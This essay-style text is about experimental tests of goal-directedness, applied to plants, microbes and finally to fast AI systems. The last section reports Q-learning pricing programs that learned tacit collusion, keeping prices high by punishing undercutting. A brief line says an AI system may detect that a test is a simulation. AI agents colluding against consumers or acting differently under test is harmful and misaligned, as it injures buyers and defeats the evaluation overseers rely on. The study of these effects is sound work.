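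The upright seedlings bent slightly in pulses about three hours apart, although nobody had disturbed them. Without them for comparison, a tester could easily have mistaken the same pulses in the tilted seedlings for corrections.

### A shoot's memory of a tilt

The speed of this response depends on several processes that run at very different speeds. Chauvet, Moulia and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the hierarchy of processes and time-scales that control the tropic response*, separated these processes by tilting wheat seedlings 45° for between 2 and 35 minutes, then setting them upright. They tested 9 to 27 seedlings at each duration.

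Even the shortest tilts made the seedlings bend, but only after a delay of about 15 minutes. A seedling tilted briefly was therefore already upright again when it began to bend, so it bent away from vertical. This apparent failure is what a system with late information would produce, like the trading program that keeps selling because its reports are out of date. The seedlings returned to upright after a few swings.

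Longer tilts produced faster bending, up to a limit. Some step after the starch grains slide must add up the signal over time, because the sliding is too quick to explain this effect. It took only about two minutes, and when Chauvet and colleagues spun seedlings in a centrifuge at three times normal gravity, the grains slid three times faster while the bending response stayed the same. The researchers estimated the memory of this later step at about 20 minutes. Growth is the slowest process, with a characteristic time of about 1,200 minutes.

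In their model, a tilt that lasts for a time Δt produces a fraction

1 − e^(−Δt/τₘ)

of the signal from a permanent tilt, where τₘ is the memory time. The value that best fitted the bending data was 13 minutes. A 3-minute tilt then produces 21% of the full signal, an 8-minute tilt 46% and a 35-minute tilt 93%. The model's seedlings returned to upright more slowly than real ones, probably because it left out curvature sensing.

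*Spatio-temporal integration in plant tropisms* (Meroz, Bastien and Mahadevan, 2019) extended the idea to light as well as gravity. Its model calculates a shoot's response from its whole history of stimuli, with a weight for each past moment. The model reproduces the general pattern of classical experiments in which shoots summed brief or interrupted stimuli.

This summing affects which disturbances a tester can use. In a seedling with a memory time of 13 minutes, rocking in a 10-minute cycle produces a signal 12% as large as very slow rocking through the same angles does. Rocking every few seconds, as wind does, produces almost no signal. A tester who shook the pot and waited for a correction could wrongly conclude that a healthy seedling doesn't respond to gravity.

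### A poplar against its own weight

A record of the movement alone can't rule out passive settling. *A quantitative model for spatio-temporal dynamics of root gravitropism* shows that, at small angles, the equation for a turning root has the same form as that for a damped oscillator, such as a pendulum in honey. Bending a tree's woody stem stores elastic energy in its older wood, so the stem might spring straight again without sensing anything.

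In *Proprioception drives tension wood formation for autotropic straightening and postural control*, Caulus, Hartmann and colleagues (2026) tested this on young poplars about 25 cm tall. They laid the trees on their sides in chambers lit evenly from all directions and photographed them every half hour. Three trees stayed there for 21 days as controls. Their stems sagged for about five days, then rose, formed an even curve by about day 10, and straightened from the top down until they were upright.

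The stem's weight acts as a steady push. A spring would have stayed sagged under it, but the poplars lifted themselves. If the test had stopped on day 5, it would have shown only movement away from the supposed goal.

Seven other trees began in the same way. After 10 to 12 days, Caulus and colleagues started turning them slowly around a horizontal axis, twice a minute. The starch grains then never settle on one side, so the stem can't detect which way is up, but the tree still has the light and water it needs to grow. The stems kept curving for some days, then bent back until they were almost straight, although they weren't pointing up.

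The straightening could still have been springback, especially since the rotation also keeps changing the direction in which the stem's weight pulls on it. The new wood provided better evidence. Poplars bend their woody parts with tension wood, which tends to shrink as it matures and pulls the stem toward the side where it forms. Tension wood formed on the upper side while the stems were rising. After the rotation began, it formed on the lower side, on the outside of the curve, where it would pull the stem straight. The same switch took place higher up in the control trees, so the rotation didn't create it. Springback doesn't require new wood, so although it may have helped, the tree was clearly also straightening itself.

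The results also make the goal harder to name. "Upright" doesn't describe the rotating stems, which straightened in another direction, and "straight" doesn't describe the control trees, which first had to curve. The model treats the final posture as a balance between the two. If the base stays horizontal, the angle that remains at the tip is

A = 2 arctan(e^(−B))

Caulus and colleagues measured a B of 2.17, which gives a tilt of 13° from vertical. Doubling the length of the part that can bend would reduce the tilt to about 1.5°, so growth could explain why the real trees ended up fully upright.

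*A Unified Model of Shoot Tropism in Plants* (Bastien, Douady and Moulia, 2015) models a shoot whose tip settles at an angle that depends on the directions of both gravity and light. A tester who assumed the goal was to grow vertically would report a lasting error in a shoot near a window, even though the shoot may have settled where its responses to gravity and light balance.

### Blocking the poplar's route

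The rotation blocked only a signal. A tester could block a route by clamping the lowest 10 cm of a horizontal stem so that it can't bend, then checking whether the rest of the stem compensates. The measured sensitivities imply that about 22 cm of the stem can bend, so 12 cm would remain. The model then predicts that the tip would stop about 35° from vertical until new growth brought it closer, compared with 13° without the clamp. If the tip got clearly closer to vertical than 35°, something beyond the two known responses must be compensating for the clamp. If it stopped at 35°, each part of the stem would only be responding as usual. Caulus and colleagues did not run this test.

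Other experiments have blocked plants' usual way of sensing gravity. Trewavas (2026), in *Aspects of plant intelligence (ii)*, cites studies in which plants without starch still responded strongly to gravity, as did stumps with their tips cut off. He argues that plants have a backup sensor. The weight of a tilted stem compresses its lower side and stretches its upper side, and he suggests that cells detect the difference through calcium channels. In shoots, the response of cut stumps is weak evidence for a backup, because shoots have gravity-sensing cells along their whole length. The starchless plants are better evidence, but they don't show what the other sensor is, and Trewavas presents his mechanism as a hypothesis for others to test.

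The poplar data therefore support calling the stem goal-directed as defined here, because it moves toward a particular posture against a steady load, changes its own growth to do so, and stops rising when it loses the signal from gravity. The data don't show that it can find a new route when its usual one is blocked. All ten trees also came from a single clone, so they provide little evidence of how much poplars differ, although the movement resembles that of many other species.

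### Different routes to a flower, a pole and a host

Trewavas gives a much broader example of equifinality. A flowering plant can grow from a seed, a single cell, a damaged embryo, or a cutting from a root, stem or leaf. He calls such cases the essence of biological purpose. But any open system that reaches a steady state shows equifinality, as von Bertalanffy pointed out for sea urchin embryos. The way the plant grows is stronger evidence of goal-directedness, because it depends on what is missing. A stem cutting grows roots, while a root cutting grows a shoot.

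Researchers can test climbing plants for adjustments made on the way to a target. In *Flexible control of movement in plants*, Guerra, Peressotti and colleagues (2019) tracked pea tendrils in three dimensions as they approached a thin or a thick pole. Before touching the pole, the tendrils opened by different amounts depending on its thickness. When the researchers replaced the poles with pictures of them, the difference disappeared.

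The pictures are a good control for a fixed pattern of movement, because a tendril that always opened the same way would not have distinguished the poles. They don't show what the plant senses, because a flat picture lacks a pole's shadow, smell and effect on the surrounding air and soil. Later work from the same group varied the buried part of the pole separately and suggests that the roots contribute to sensing the pole.

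The group also reported that pea plants change speed depending on how difficult the support is to grasp, and that they make extra small movements during the approach when the task requires more precision. The researchers interpret these as corrections made during the movement. This calls for caution, because the wheat seedlings produced regular pulses of bending with nothing to correct, and the peas' small movements may be a similar rhythm. A rhythm is a less likely explanation for a difference between thin and thick poles, but moving the pole during the approach would be a more direct test. If the small movements are corrections, they should shift toward the pole's new position, and plants with no pole should show no such shift.

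*Decision Making in Plants* (Lee, Segundo-Ortin and Calvo, 2023) collects cases in which plants seem to choose between targets. Dodder, a parasitic plant, grows toward tomato plants rather than wheat. If wheat is the only host nearby, dodder grows toward it, but more slowly and with fewer tendrils. Seedlings of the vine *Monstera gigantea* grow toward dark patches, which are usually tree trunks, then grow toward light once they reach a trunk.

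Barandiaran and Rama require goal-directed behavior to change after success, and the vine's switch resembles such a change. A tester would still have to rule out a timer, which would make the seedling switch at the same age whether or not it had found a trunk. One way is to place trunks at different distances.

In another example, researchers split each pea plant's roots between two pots with the same average nutrient level, one constant and one fluctuating. When the average was low, the plants grew more roots in the fluctuating pot, and when it was high enough to meet their needs, they grew more in the constant one. This fits a theory of how animals should take risks when foraging.

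The roots' preference may have a simpler explanation. Suppose that, at low levels, root growth rises with the square of the nutrient level. A constant level of 1 then produces 1 unit of growth, while a level that alternates between 0 and 2 produces an average of (0 + 4)/2, or 2 units. The roots would grow more in the fluctuating pot without the plant comparing anything. If growth levels off when nutrients are plentiful, they would grow more in the constant pot. A tester could distinguish the two explanations by giving each plant only one kind of pot. If plants in separate pots show the same differences in growth, comparison isn't needed to explain them.

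### Can peas learn by association?

The best-known claim about plant learning also involves peas. In *Learning by Association in Plants*, Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016) grew seedlings in Y-shaped mazes and trained them for three days with a fan and a blue light. The fan always came on before the light, in the same arm of the maze for some seedlings and in the opposite arm for others. The researchers then ran the fan alone, placed so that it predicted light in the arm opposite the one last lit.

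Of the seedlings trained with the fan and light together, 62% grew into the predicted arm, as did 69% of those trained with the two apart. Control seedlings that had the same training but no fan during the test all grew toward the last position of the light. The fan did not affect which way untrained seedlings grew.

The control seedlings matter because 62% and 69% are not far from the even split expected if the fan merely disrupted the seedlings' usual growth toward the last light. Untrained seedlings ignored the fan, which rules out a simple attraction to moving air but not this kind of disruption.

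Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the experiment with a larger sample and a fully blinded analysis, in which the scorers didn't know how each plant had been trained. The fan's position had no detectable effect on where trained seedlings grew. Gagliano and colleagues replied that Markel's protocol was unsuitable for testing associative learning. One difficulty was that Markel's seedlings grew toward the last light much less reliably than the original ones had. Markel defended the replication in a response.

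A seedling that barely responds to light has little reason to learn what predicts it, so it is a poor subject for this test. The replication is therefore weaker evidence against learning than its sample size suggests. But the original claim still needs support, and an effect that disappears in a larger, blinded study doesn't yet have it. A useful next experiment would show that untrained seedlings follow the light in the new setup before training begins.

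Neither result settles whether peas are goal-directed. A thermostat regulates temperature without learning, and a poplar can right itself without associating one event with another. Learning matters for the stricter test that Kenton and colleagues proposed, which requires a system to change its behavior when the consequences of its actions change. A pea that could learn from a fan would be more likely to pass that test. Markel's result leaves peas without this evidence, but it doesn't weaken the evidence that shoots correct their posture.

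Other claims about plant memory need similar care. Rosciglione (2026), in *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, discusses *Mimosa pudica*, which folds its leaves when touched. After repeated harmless stimuli it folds them less, and the change persists. She counts a lasting change as learning only if the plant later uses what it has retained in a way that depends on the situation. Plants that flower only after a cold winter, for example, retain a trace of the cold, but that alone doesn't show that they have learned anything.

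### Purpose or evolved growth response?

Trewavas reads nearly all of this behavior as purposeful. He defines intelligence as behavior that varies adaptively during an individual's lifetime, and biological purpose as goal-directed behavior, with no implication of conscious control. By these definitions, a plant that grows more roots in dry soil is intelligent. He also argues from language. In his view, saying that a seed germinates "to make" a new plant, rather than "and makes" one, identifies the purpose of germination. This is his weakest argument, because we can just as easily say that a ball rolls downhill to reach the bottom.

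Lee and colleagues argue more narrowly that an organism decides when it selects between courses of action by evaluating information about them, and that anyone who accepts that bacteria decide in this sense should accept that plants do too. Their argument depends on what a plant compares, which the experiment with two pots does not settle.

Lincoln Taiz, David Robinson and several colleagues argued in *Plants Neither Possess nor Require Consciousness* (2019) that the likelihood of plants being conscious is effectively nil, because plants have nothing comparable to the complex brains that consciousness seems to require. They attributed plant behavior to inherited responses shaped by natural selection, not to choices by the individual plant.

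Rosciglione's 2026 position lies between these views. She rejects plant intelligence in the strong sense of conscious or deliberate problem solving, and prefers to describe plant behavior as "distributed adaptive regulation" shaped by evolution. But she allows a minimal, non-conscious kind of cognition when a plant combines several signals, selects flexibly among responses and uses information from the past. Since Trewavas doesn't claim conscious control either, much of their disagreement comes from how broadly each uses the word "intelligence".

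Researchers disagree about what counts as behavior. One widely cited definition excludes responses that are easier to understand as development, which would rule out most of what plants do. Cvrčková, Žárský and Markoš (2016), in *Plant Studies May Lead Us to Rethink the Concept of Behavior*, propose defining behavior as the observable consequences of a living thing's choices. By "choice" they mean only that the organism takes one of at least two possible paths, with no mind involved. A tester can accept either definition, because a stem's angle changes in the same way whether its growth is called behavior or development.

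More evidence may not resolve the disagreement about plant intelligence. Khattar, Calvo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding interdisciplinary perspectives of plant intelligence*, surveyed 150 plant scientists and graduate students, of whom 119 finished the questionnaire. Opinions about plant intelligence were associated with personal beliefs, but not with professional expertise or familiarity with the evidence. However, only about 10% of those invited by email took part, and all participants first read a short essay introducing the idea of plant intelligence.

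Under these tests, a growth response can be both evolved and goal-directed, as the plankton's swimming was. Even if Taiz and Robinson are right about consciousness, the poplar would still pass the steady-push test.

The two readings lead to different predictions only in conditions where a plant's inherited response is wrong. Suppose a tester connects a lamp to a sensor so that the lamp dims when a seedling leans toward it and brightens when the seedling leans away. A seedling with a fixed response would keep growing toward the lamp and lose light. One that could adapt within its lifetime would eventually lean away, but the tester would have to allow days or weeks for this.

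## The tests applied to microbes

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* recovers from a sudden change in its chemical surroundings in under an hour. By comparison, if a poplar needs three weeks to right itself, ten successive recoveries take seven months. Testers can also disturb thousands of bacteria at once in a single drop of liquid. Biologists know most of the proteins involved in the bacterium's response and can add, remove or weaken them one at a time, then repeat the disturbance, which is much harder to do with a tree.

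### Runs, tumbles and a steady rate

*E. coli* swims by spinning thin filaments called flagella. While their motors turn counterclockwise, the cell swims fairly straight for about a second, which biologists call a run. When a few motors switch to clockwise, the filaments separate and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second, then sets off in a new random direction. The cell can't turn toward food and can only change how often it tumbles.

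The cell is also too small to compare chemical levels at its two ends, so, as biocircuits' *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway* explains, it compares them over time as it swims. If an attractant's concentration is rising, the cell tumbles less often, so runs toward the attractant last longer. The resulting drift is slow, which is why Lee and McShea's persistence scores for *E. coli* were only about 0.04.

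This method works only if the cell adjusts to the level of attractant around it. If more attractant always meant fewer tumbles, a cell in rich surroundings would hardly ever tumble and couldn't respond to a further rise. Experimenters can see the adjustment by mixing a large dose of attractant evenly into the liquid, so that no direction is better than another. Tumbling almost stops, then recovers halfway in about ten minutes and settles within a few percent of its old rate, although the attractant is still there. Biologists call this exact adaptation. If the recovery is exponential, its time constant τ is 10/ln 2, or about 14 minutes.

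The lasting dose is a steady push, so the full return suggests an integrating controller.

### How the return works

The cell's receptors switch between an active state, which leads to tumbles, and an inactive one. Attractant makes them inactive, and small chemical tags called methyl groups make them active again. The enzyme CheR adds the tags, and the enzyme CheB removes them.

Earlier models produced an exact return only if the reaction rates had precisely the right values. Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, proposed a mechanism that needs no such luck. CheR works at a constant top speed, and CheB removes tags only from active receptors. In the simplest version, the number of tagged receptors, M, changes at the rate

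dM/dt = V_R − V_B · A/(K + A)

where A is the total receptor activity, V_R and V_B are the top speeds of the two enzymes, and K is the activity at which CheB works at half its top speed. Tagging stops changing only when

A = K · V_R/(V_B − V_R)

The amount of attractant doesn't appear in this expression, so activity returns to the same value after any dose. If V_B is three times V_R, for example, the resting activity is K/2. Doubling the amount of CheR raises the resting activity to 2K, four times as high, but the cell still returns exactly to that level after any dose.

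Barkai and Leibler tested a fuller model by creating 6,157 versions with randomly altered reaction rates and protein levels. When they raised or lowered every parameter by a factor of two, more than 80% of the versions still came within 15% of perfect adaptation. Adaptation time varied widely across the versions.

In 1999, biologists reported the same pattern in living cells they had engineered so they could set the amount of CheR. The table gives some of the results that biocircuits reproduces. Precision is the tumbling rate before the dose divided by the rate after recovery, so 1 means the rate returned exactly to its value before the dose.

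| CheR, relative to normal | Adaptation time | Resting tumbles per second | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 22 min | 0.19 | 1.13 |
| 0.79 | 13 min | 0.35 | 1.16 |
| 1.2 | 9 min | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| 2.2 | 5 min | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 3.3 | 3 min | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 5.7 | 1 min | 0.65 | 0.98 |

The adaptation time changed more than twentyfold and the resting rate more than threefold, while the precision varied by no more than the measurement error. A tester who checked every culture five minutes after the dose would have missed this steady precision. By then the cells with the most CheR would have undone about 97% of the disturbance and those with the least only about 15%, although both would eventually recover fully.

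Active receptors also switch CheB into a faster form, and many biologists had expected this other feedback loop to make adaptation precise. But cells whose CheB lacked the part that receives this signal still adapted about as precisely as normal cells.

### Does an exact return imply feedback?

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, showed that Barkai and Leibler's model contains an integrating controller. Near the resting activity, A₀, the equation for tagging is roughly

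dM/dt = −g(A − A₀)

with g a constant. The tags therefore add up past errors, just as the trading program's sales do. Yi and colleagues went further and argued that any robust form of exact adaptation needs integral feedback of some kind.

An exact return to the old output doesn't by itself prove that a system measures its output. Sontag (2025), in *Dynamic response phenotypes and model discrimination in systems and synthetic biology*, describes another arrangement, incoherent feedforward, in which a signal produces a fast effect and a slower opposite one. If the two effects are equally strong, the output returns to its old value without anything measuring it.

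In experiments with artificial gene circuits, a feedforward circuit kept its output steadier than a negative feedback circuit did. In the feedback circuit, a protein suppressed its own production. Even with strong suppression, the amount of protein rose with roughly the square root of the number of gene copies, so a hundred times as many copies would give about ten times as much protein. The feedforward circuit held its output nearly constant over a wide range of copy numbers. A tester who judged only by steadiness would have mistaken the feedforward circuit for the one with feedback.

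Altering a system's components helps to distinguish feedback from feedforward, because feedforward relies on a balance that most changes would upset. The *E. coli* cells kept their precision across a fourteenfold range of CheR levels, which is good evidence for feedback. Rhythmic signals can also help, because feedforward systems of a broad class always settle into the rhythm of their input, as Sontag notes. If a system adapts to constant signals but responds every 20 seconds to pulses that arrive every 10, it must contain negative feedback. A smell-sensing nerve cell in the worm *C. elegans* failed to keep time with rapid pulses, which ruled out feedforward as the only mechanism. Keeping time would not have shown which mechanism was at work, since many feedback systems do that too.

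A theorem supports Yi and colleagues' broader argument, but Sontag cautions that it holds only under technical assumptions. Applying it may also require rewriting the system in new variables, and the resulting integrator may not correspond to any particular set of molecules. In a less familiar microbe, a tester would therefore learn little from an exact return about which molecules to look for.

The return also has limits. *Precision and kinetics of adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis* reports that cells with only one type of receptor measurably lose precision at attractant levels as low as 10 micromolar. Its modeling suggests that tagging slows down as free sites for tags become scarce, which leaves the cell with little capacity to compensate further.

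### What does the bacterium control?

The controlled variable is evidently the activity of the cell's receptors. The tumbling rate also returns after every dose of attractant, but only because it depends on that activity. The doses alone can't show which of the two the cell holds steady, because attractant acts on the receptors first and so changes both. Biologists therefore need a disturbance further along the pathway, such as deleting CheZ, a protein that helps to switch off the signal from the receptors to the motors. When they deleted it, the tumbling rate rose from 0.44 to 1.6 per second and stayed there. A dose of attractant then lowered the rate for a while, and it returned to about 1.6.

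Even receptor activity stays at its resting value only while the surroundings are constant. *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Dufour, Fu and colleagues, 2014) points out that a swimming cell's turns determine what it senses next, which can keep its sensors away from their resting state. A cell swimming up a gradient meets a steadily growing disturbance that leaves a lasting error, as repeated forced purchases do in the trading program. The cell therefore tumbles less than usual for as long as it climbs, which steers it. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* suggests that exact adaptation may be a consequence of how the cell senses change over time. If so, a tester who studied only well-mixed liquid would mistake adaptation, which is part of the steering mechanism, for the goal.

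Position is no better a candidate, because the cells don't return to any particular place. If a tester moves the source of attractant, the cells drift toward its new location. "Higher concentrations of attractant" fits this behavior, but it describes a direction of travel, with no fixed value to maintain.

Food is the most natural candidate for the goal of *E. coli*'s swimming, and a tester can check it by offering an attractant with no food value. *E. coli* swims toward methyl-aspartate even though it can't live on it. The behavior follows the chemical, although natural selection probably favored it because it helps the bacterium find food. Okasha's plankton showed the same difference between a goal (constant light) and a function.

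### Yeast at the wrong rhythm

Salt draws water out of a yeast cell and lowers the pressure inside it. The cell responds by making and retaining glycerol, which draws the water back. A protein called Hog1 enters the cell's nucleus within minutes, helps start this response, and leaves once the pressure recovers, even if the salt remains. According to Sontag, this return depends on a single integrator between Hog1 and the buildup of glycerol.

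Biologists raised and lowered salt levels at regular intervals to find out which process sets the speed of the cells' response. The speed depended mostly on a fast feedback through Hog1 that doesn't require the cells to make new proteins. After large shocks, a slower feedback through gene activity helped the cells respond faster the next time.

Mitchell, Wei and Lim (2015), in *Oscillatory stress stimulation uncovers an Achilles’ heel*, tried a much wider range of rhythms and measured growth. They switched the liquid around the cells between no added salt and 0.4 molar potassium chloride, in cycles lasting from half a minute to 128 minutes. The cells spent half their time in salt whatever the cycle length, so total exposure was the same. Very short and very long cycles slowed the cells' growth only moderately, but an eight-minute cycle slowed it severely.

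The protective response itself caused at least part of the harm. One lasting increase in salt raised the activity of the protective genes about 50-fold, peaking after two hours. Eight hours of the harmful rhythm raised it about 450-fold and also switched on a separate program that normally responds to starvation. Deleting one of the cell's two salt-sensing branches improved growth at this rhythm, but deleting the whole protective pathway did not, because the cells still needed some protection.

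A rough calculation shows why intermediate rhythms are the worst. Suppose each rise in salt triggers a signal that peaks after five minutes and then fades,

r(t) = (t/5) · e^(1 − t/5)

with t in minutes, and that removing the salt ends the signal at once and resets the system. The average signal is then 6% of its peak value in a one-minute cycle, 40% in a 16-minute cycle and 11% in a 128-minute cycle. Short cycles cut the signal off before it builds up, and in long ones the cell spends most of its time fully adapted or out of the salt. The more detailed model that Mitchell and colleagues used also peaked at 16 minutes. *A quantitative study of the Hog1 MAPK response to fluctuating osmotic stress* had found a similar pattern in an earlier model, with almost no response to very brief pulses.

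Mitchell and colleagues call the result a "sensory misperception", because the cells respond as though the salt level kept rising step after step. They then engineered a strain that could not restart its response so quickly. This strain grew faster than ordinary yeast under the oscillations and equally well after a single step. But it grew more slowly when the salt rose gradually, as it would in a drying puddle, so the quick restart is useful in conditions that yeast is likely to meet in nature.

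*Yeast cell responses and survival during periodic osmotic stress* tested a stronger stress, 1 molar sorbitol, in cycles of 12 to 480 minutes. Cells divided 2.2 times more slowly in a 12-minute cycle than in a 192-minute one, and 3.8 times more slowly when sugar was scarce. Mutants with defects in the Hog1 pathway also slowed down as the cycles got shorter, so overreaction may not explain all of the harm. The experiment included no cycles shorter than 12 minutes, so it couldn't show whether growth recovers in faster cycles, as it did in salt.

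This damage isn't evidence against goal-directedness if the candidate goal is a steady internal pressure, but it would be if the candidate were fast growth. A tester who ran only one-minute and 32-minute cycles might have missed the problem.

### Stentor's sequence of escapes

Bacteria and yeast mostly repeat one kind of correction, but *Stentor roeseli*, a trumpet-shaped single cell that anchors itself to pond debris, has several. In 1906 the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings described its response to a continuing stream of irritating particles. It first bends away, then reverses the beating of the tiny hairs around its mouth, then contracts into its tube, and finally lets go and swims off.

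Other researchers failed to reproduce this in 1967, and many biologists stopped believing it. But the 1967 experiments used a different species, *Stentor coeruleus*, which swims about much more. Joseph Dexter, Sudhakaran Prabakaran and Jeremy Gunawardena tested the original species in 2019, using plastic beads as the irritant. Individual cells varied a great deal and often skipped steps, but across many trials the responses tended to come in the order Jennings had described.

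The sequence looks like equifinality, since each response is a different way of getting clear of the beads. It could also be a fixed program that runs to the end once triggered. A tester could tell these apart by stopping the beads as soon as the cell bends. The cell should then go back to feeding if it is responding to the irritation, but go on to contract if it is running a program.

Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena found that the choice in the final step, between contracting and letting go, was consistent with a fair coin toss. A coin would produce five contractions in a row about 3% of the time, so a cell that contracts five times and then swims away is not necessarily responding to repeated failure. If the cell were counting its failures, its chance of leaving should rise with each contraction instead of staying the same.

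### The slime mold and the missing shock

The slime mold *Physarum polycephalum* is a single giant cell with many nuclei, and it crawls so slowly that people normally film it in time-lapse. In 2008 Tetsu Saigusa and colleagues exposed molds to three spells of cool, dry air at regular intervals, such as an hour apart, and the molds slowed down during each one. The researchers then kept the air warm and moist, but many of the molds still slowed down when a fourth spell was due.

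The effect appeared at several different intervals, so a built-in clock with one fixed period can't explain it. Saigusa and colleagues proposed that the cell contains many chemical oscillators with different natural periods. The spells synchronize the oscillators whose periods match the interval between spells, and those oscillators stay synchronized for a while afterward. This explains the timing without assuming that the cell stores a representation of the future.

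The result is better evidence of anticipation than of a goal. Slowing down doesn't keep the cold air away, and the experiment did not show that slowing down protects the mold. A tester could check whether it does by delivering the fourth cold spell on time to some molds and at an unexpected moment to others, then comparing the damage.

### Does a complete mechanism remove the goal?

Michael Levin, one of the researchers who studied the self-sorting numbers, argues that people easily recognize goals in medium-sized things that move through ordinary space at medium speeds, but miss them almost everywhere else. A cell's goal may instead be a chemical state or a body shape. He wants researchers to settle such questions by experiment, proposing a goal, putting obstacles in the way, and keeping whichever description best lets them predict and control the system.

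The experiments on speed and mind support the first half of his argument, although similar research also found that people see purpose in random movement. His method is sound if a description must predict something new. For example, a tester could repeatedly give single *E. coli* cells an attractant followed by a harmful chemical. The known circuit has no obvious way to store the connection between the two, so the cells should keep swimming toward the attractant. If they stopped, the chemical account would be incomplete. The trial would have to be short, because *E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes in good conditions, and over many generations natural selection could change the population without any one cell learning.

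The philosopher Fermín Fulda argued in 2017 that bacteria have a form of agency. He thinks that people who assume agency requires cognition must either treat bacteria as mere automata or credit them with full-blown thought. He proposes instead that agency is an organism's capacity to respond to the opportunities and dangers in its surroundings. In his view, this capacity comes in degrees, and bacteria have a little of it without having reasons or beliefs.

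Lee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by looking at the mechanism. They distinguish the parts of *E. coli* that move it from the parts that gather and evaluate information to control the movement, and they count what the latter do as decision making. They see no need for a central controller, since a leech chooses between swimming and crawling through the combined activity of 21 separate clusters of nerve cells. The weak point is that "evaluate" can mean very little. In Barkai and Leibler's model, it amounts to comparing activity with a reference value, much as a thermostat compares the temperature with its setting.

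Critics reply that the chemistry already explains everything. In Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay, James DiFrisco describes talk of organisms' decisions as convenient shorthand for how a mechanism operates. He and Richard Gawne had argued in 2025 that biological agency is "a concept without a research program". In their view, saying that a bacterium swam toward sugar because of its agency is circular and stops further analysis. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell holds that whole organisms are real causes, and the essay illustrates this with a person making coffee, which we credit to the person and not the atoms. This example doesn't refute DiFrisco, who can accept it as another convenient shorthand. Mitchell's colleague Henry Potter more usefully suggests developing measurements for different dimensions of agency.

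DiFrisco and Gawne are right that "because of its agency" explains nothing. But a claim that a system is directed at a particular state is more specific, and it can be wrong, as deleting CheZ showed for the tumbling rate. Knowing the mechanism doesn't make such a claim false, since a homing torpedo is directed at its target even though engineers know every part of it.

The term "integral feedback" can largely replace the goal description in *E. coli*, because the cell's circuit is known. The goal description was useful before then. Biologists had measured the exact return to baseline in the 1970s, long before anyone could explain it, and Barkai and Leibler used it to choose between mechanisms. *Stentor* is still at that earlier stage, since nobody knows what makes it switch from one response to the next.

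A system's mechanism is a better guide to how it will fail than a description of its goal. "Yeast restores its internal pressure" doesn't suggest that any rhythm would be especially harmful. The model of Hog1 predicted that the most harmful rhythm would have a period of 16 minutes, which was within a factor of two of the period that slowed growth most.

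## The tests applied to fast AI systems

Nobody can watch a fast program act, so the evidence comes from a log, which can miss a whole recovery if its entries are too far apart. A script has to apply the disturbance at a moment the tester has chosen in advance, because a program with a response time of 20 milliseconds has almost recovered before a person could react. However, tests on software can often be repeated more exactly than experiments on yeast, in which biologists use a fresh batch of similar cells each time. The tester can return the same program to the same moment and disturb it again, which helps to make up for being unable to watch it.

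### Rerunning an episode with one change

Suppose a log shows that the trading program sold 9,000 shares just after a large forced purchase. The program may have been compensating for the purchase, or it may have been about to sell anyway because the price had risen. To find out, the tester can rerun the episode without the purchase.

1. Save everything the program needs to restart from a chosen moment, including its code, settings, memory, pending orders and random numbers. Save the messages it received, with their times.
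2. Rerun the episode unchanged. If the new log differs from the original, something outside the saved record affects the program. Some programs, including most language models in ordinary use, can behave differently on identical runs, so the tester needs many unchanged runs to see how much the results vary by chance.
3. Rerun the episode with one change, such as adding or removing a forced purchase, and keep everything else the same.
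4. Subtract the unchanged run from the changed one. Suppose the program would have bought 2,000 shares anyway, and its holding is 2,500 shares above the starting level 60 milliseconds after a forced purchase of 10,000. That looks like a poor recovery, but only 500 of the 2,500 shares are left over from the disturbance.
5. Repeat the test with a push in the opposite direction, and with a change that shouldn't matter if the candidate goal is correct.
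6. Start again from other moments, since one episode may be unusual.

A recorded market can't respond to new orders. If a trading program sells 10,000 extra shares in a rerun, the recorded prices stay the same, even though real buyers might have lowered their offers. The rerun is reliable only until the program's new actions would have changed the market data it received. After that, the tester needs simulated traders, and the result depends on how realistic they are. An AI system may also detect that the simulation is a test.

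### Programs that learn to set prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, avoided the problem of recorded prices by simulating the whole market. They had two learning programs set prices for competing firms. In each period, each program chose one of 15 prices at the same time as the other, knowing only the two prices from the period before. Each unit cost 1 to make. Ordinary competition would lead to a price of about 1.47, while firms acting together as a monopoly would charge about 1.9.

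The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of the estimated long-run profit from each price in each situation. There were 225 possible pairs of previous prices and 15 prices to choose from, so each table had 3,375 entries. After every period, each program updated one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

In the main experiment, the learning rate α was 0.15, so the newest result made up 15% of the updated estimate. The discount factor δ was 0.95, so profit one period later counted 95% as much as profit now. The programs chose prices at random at first, then relied more and more on their tables. Each of the 1,000 sessions normally ended when neither program's preferred choices had changed for 100,000 periods.

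Learning typically took from 400,000 to several million periods. A million periods would last nine and a half years if firms changed prices every five minutes, but less than 17 minutes if they changed them every millisecond.

Nobody had told the programs to cooperate, yet they charged more than competing firms would. Calvano and colleagues measured the result as

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

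which is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly. Δ averaged 0.85 with two firms, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

High prices alone don't show that the programs' behavior is directed at high prices, because programs that had learned badly might also charge too much. So after learning ended, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to undercut the other for a single period, then let both follow their learned rules. The other program cut its own price in the next period. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut lowered the undercutting firm's long-run profit, typically by 3–4%.

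Calvano and colleagues interpret the price war as punishment that keeps prices high by making it costly to undercut. As evidence, they point out that after a small forced cut, both prices fell even further before recovering. Simple passive settling would have brought prices straight back up, just as a ball released on the side of a bowl rolls down without first rolling higher. They also tested programs that couldn't remember past prices and programs set to maximize only immediate profit. Neither kind can sustain high prices through the threat of future punishment, and both ended up close to competitive prices. Removing the memory blocks a signal, as Powers did with his strip of cardboard, and the resulting drop in prices is good evidence that the high prices depend on responses to earlier ones.

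The programs also showed equifinality. In 92% of sessions, they returned to their usual prices from every one of the 225 possible starting pairs.

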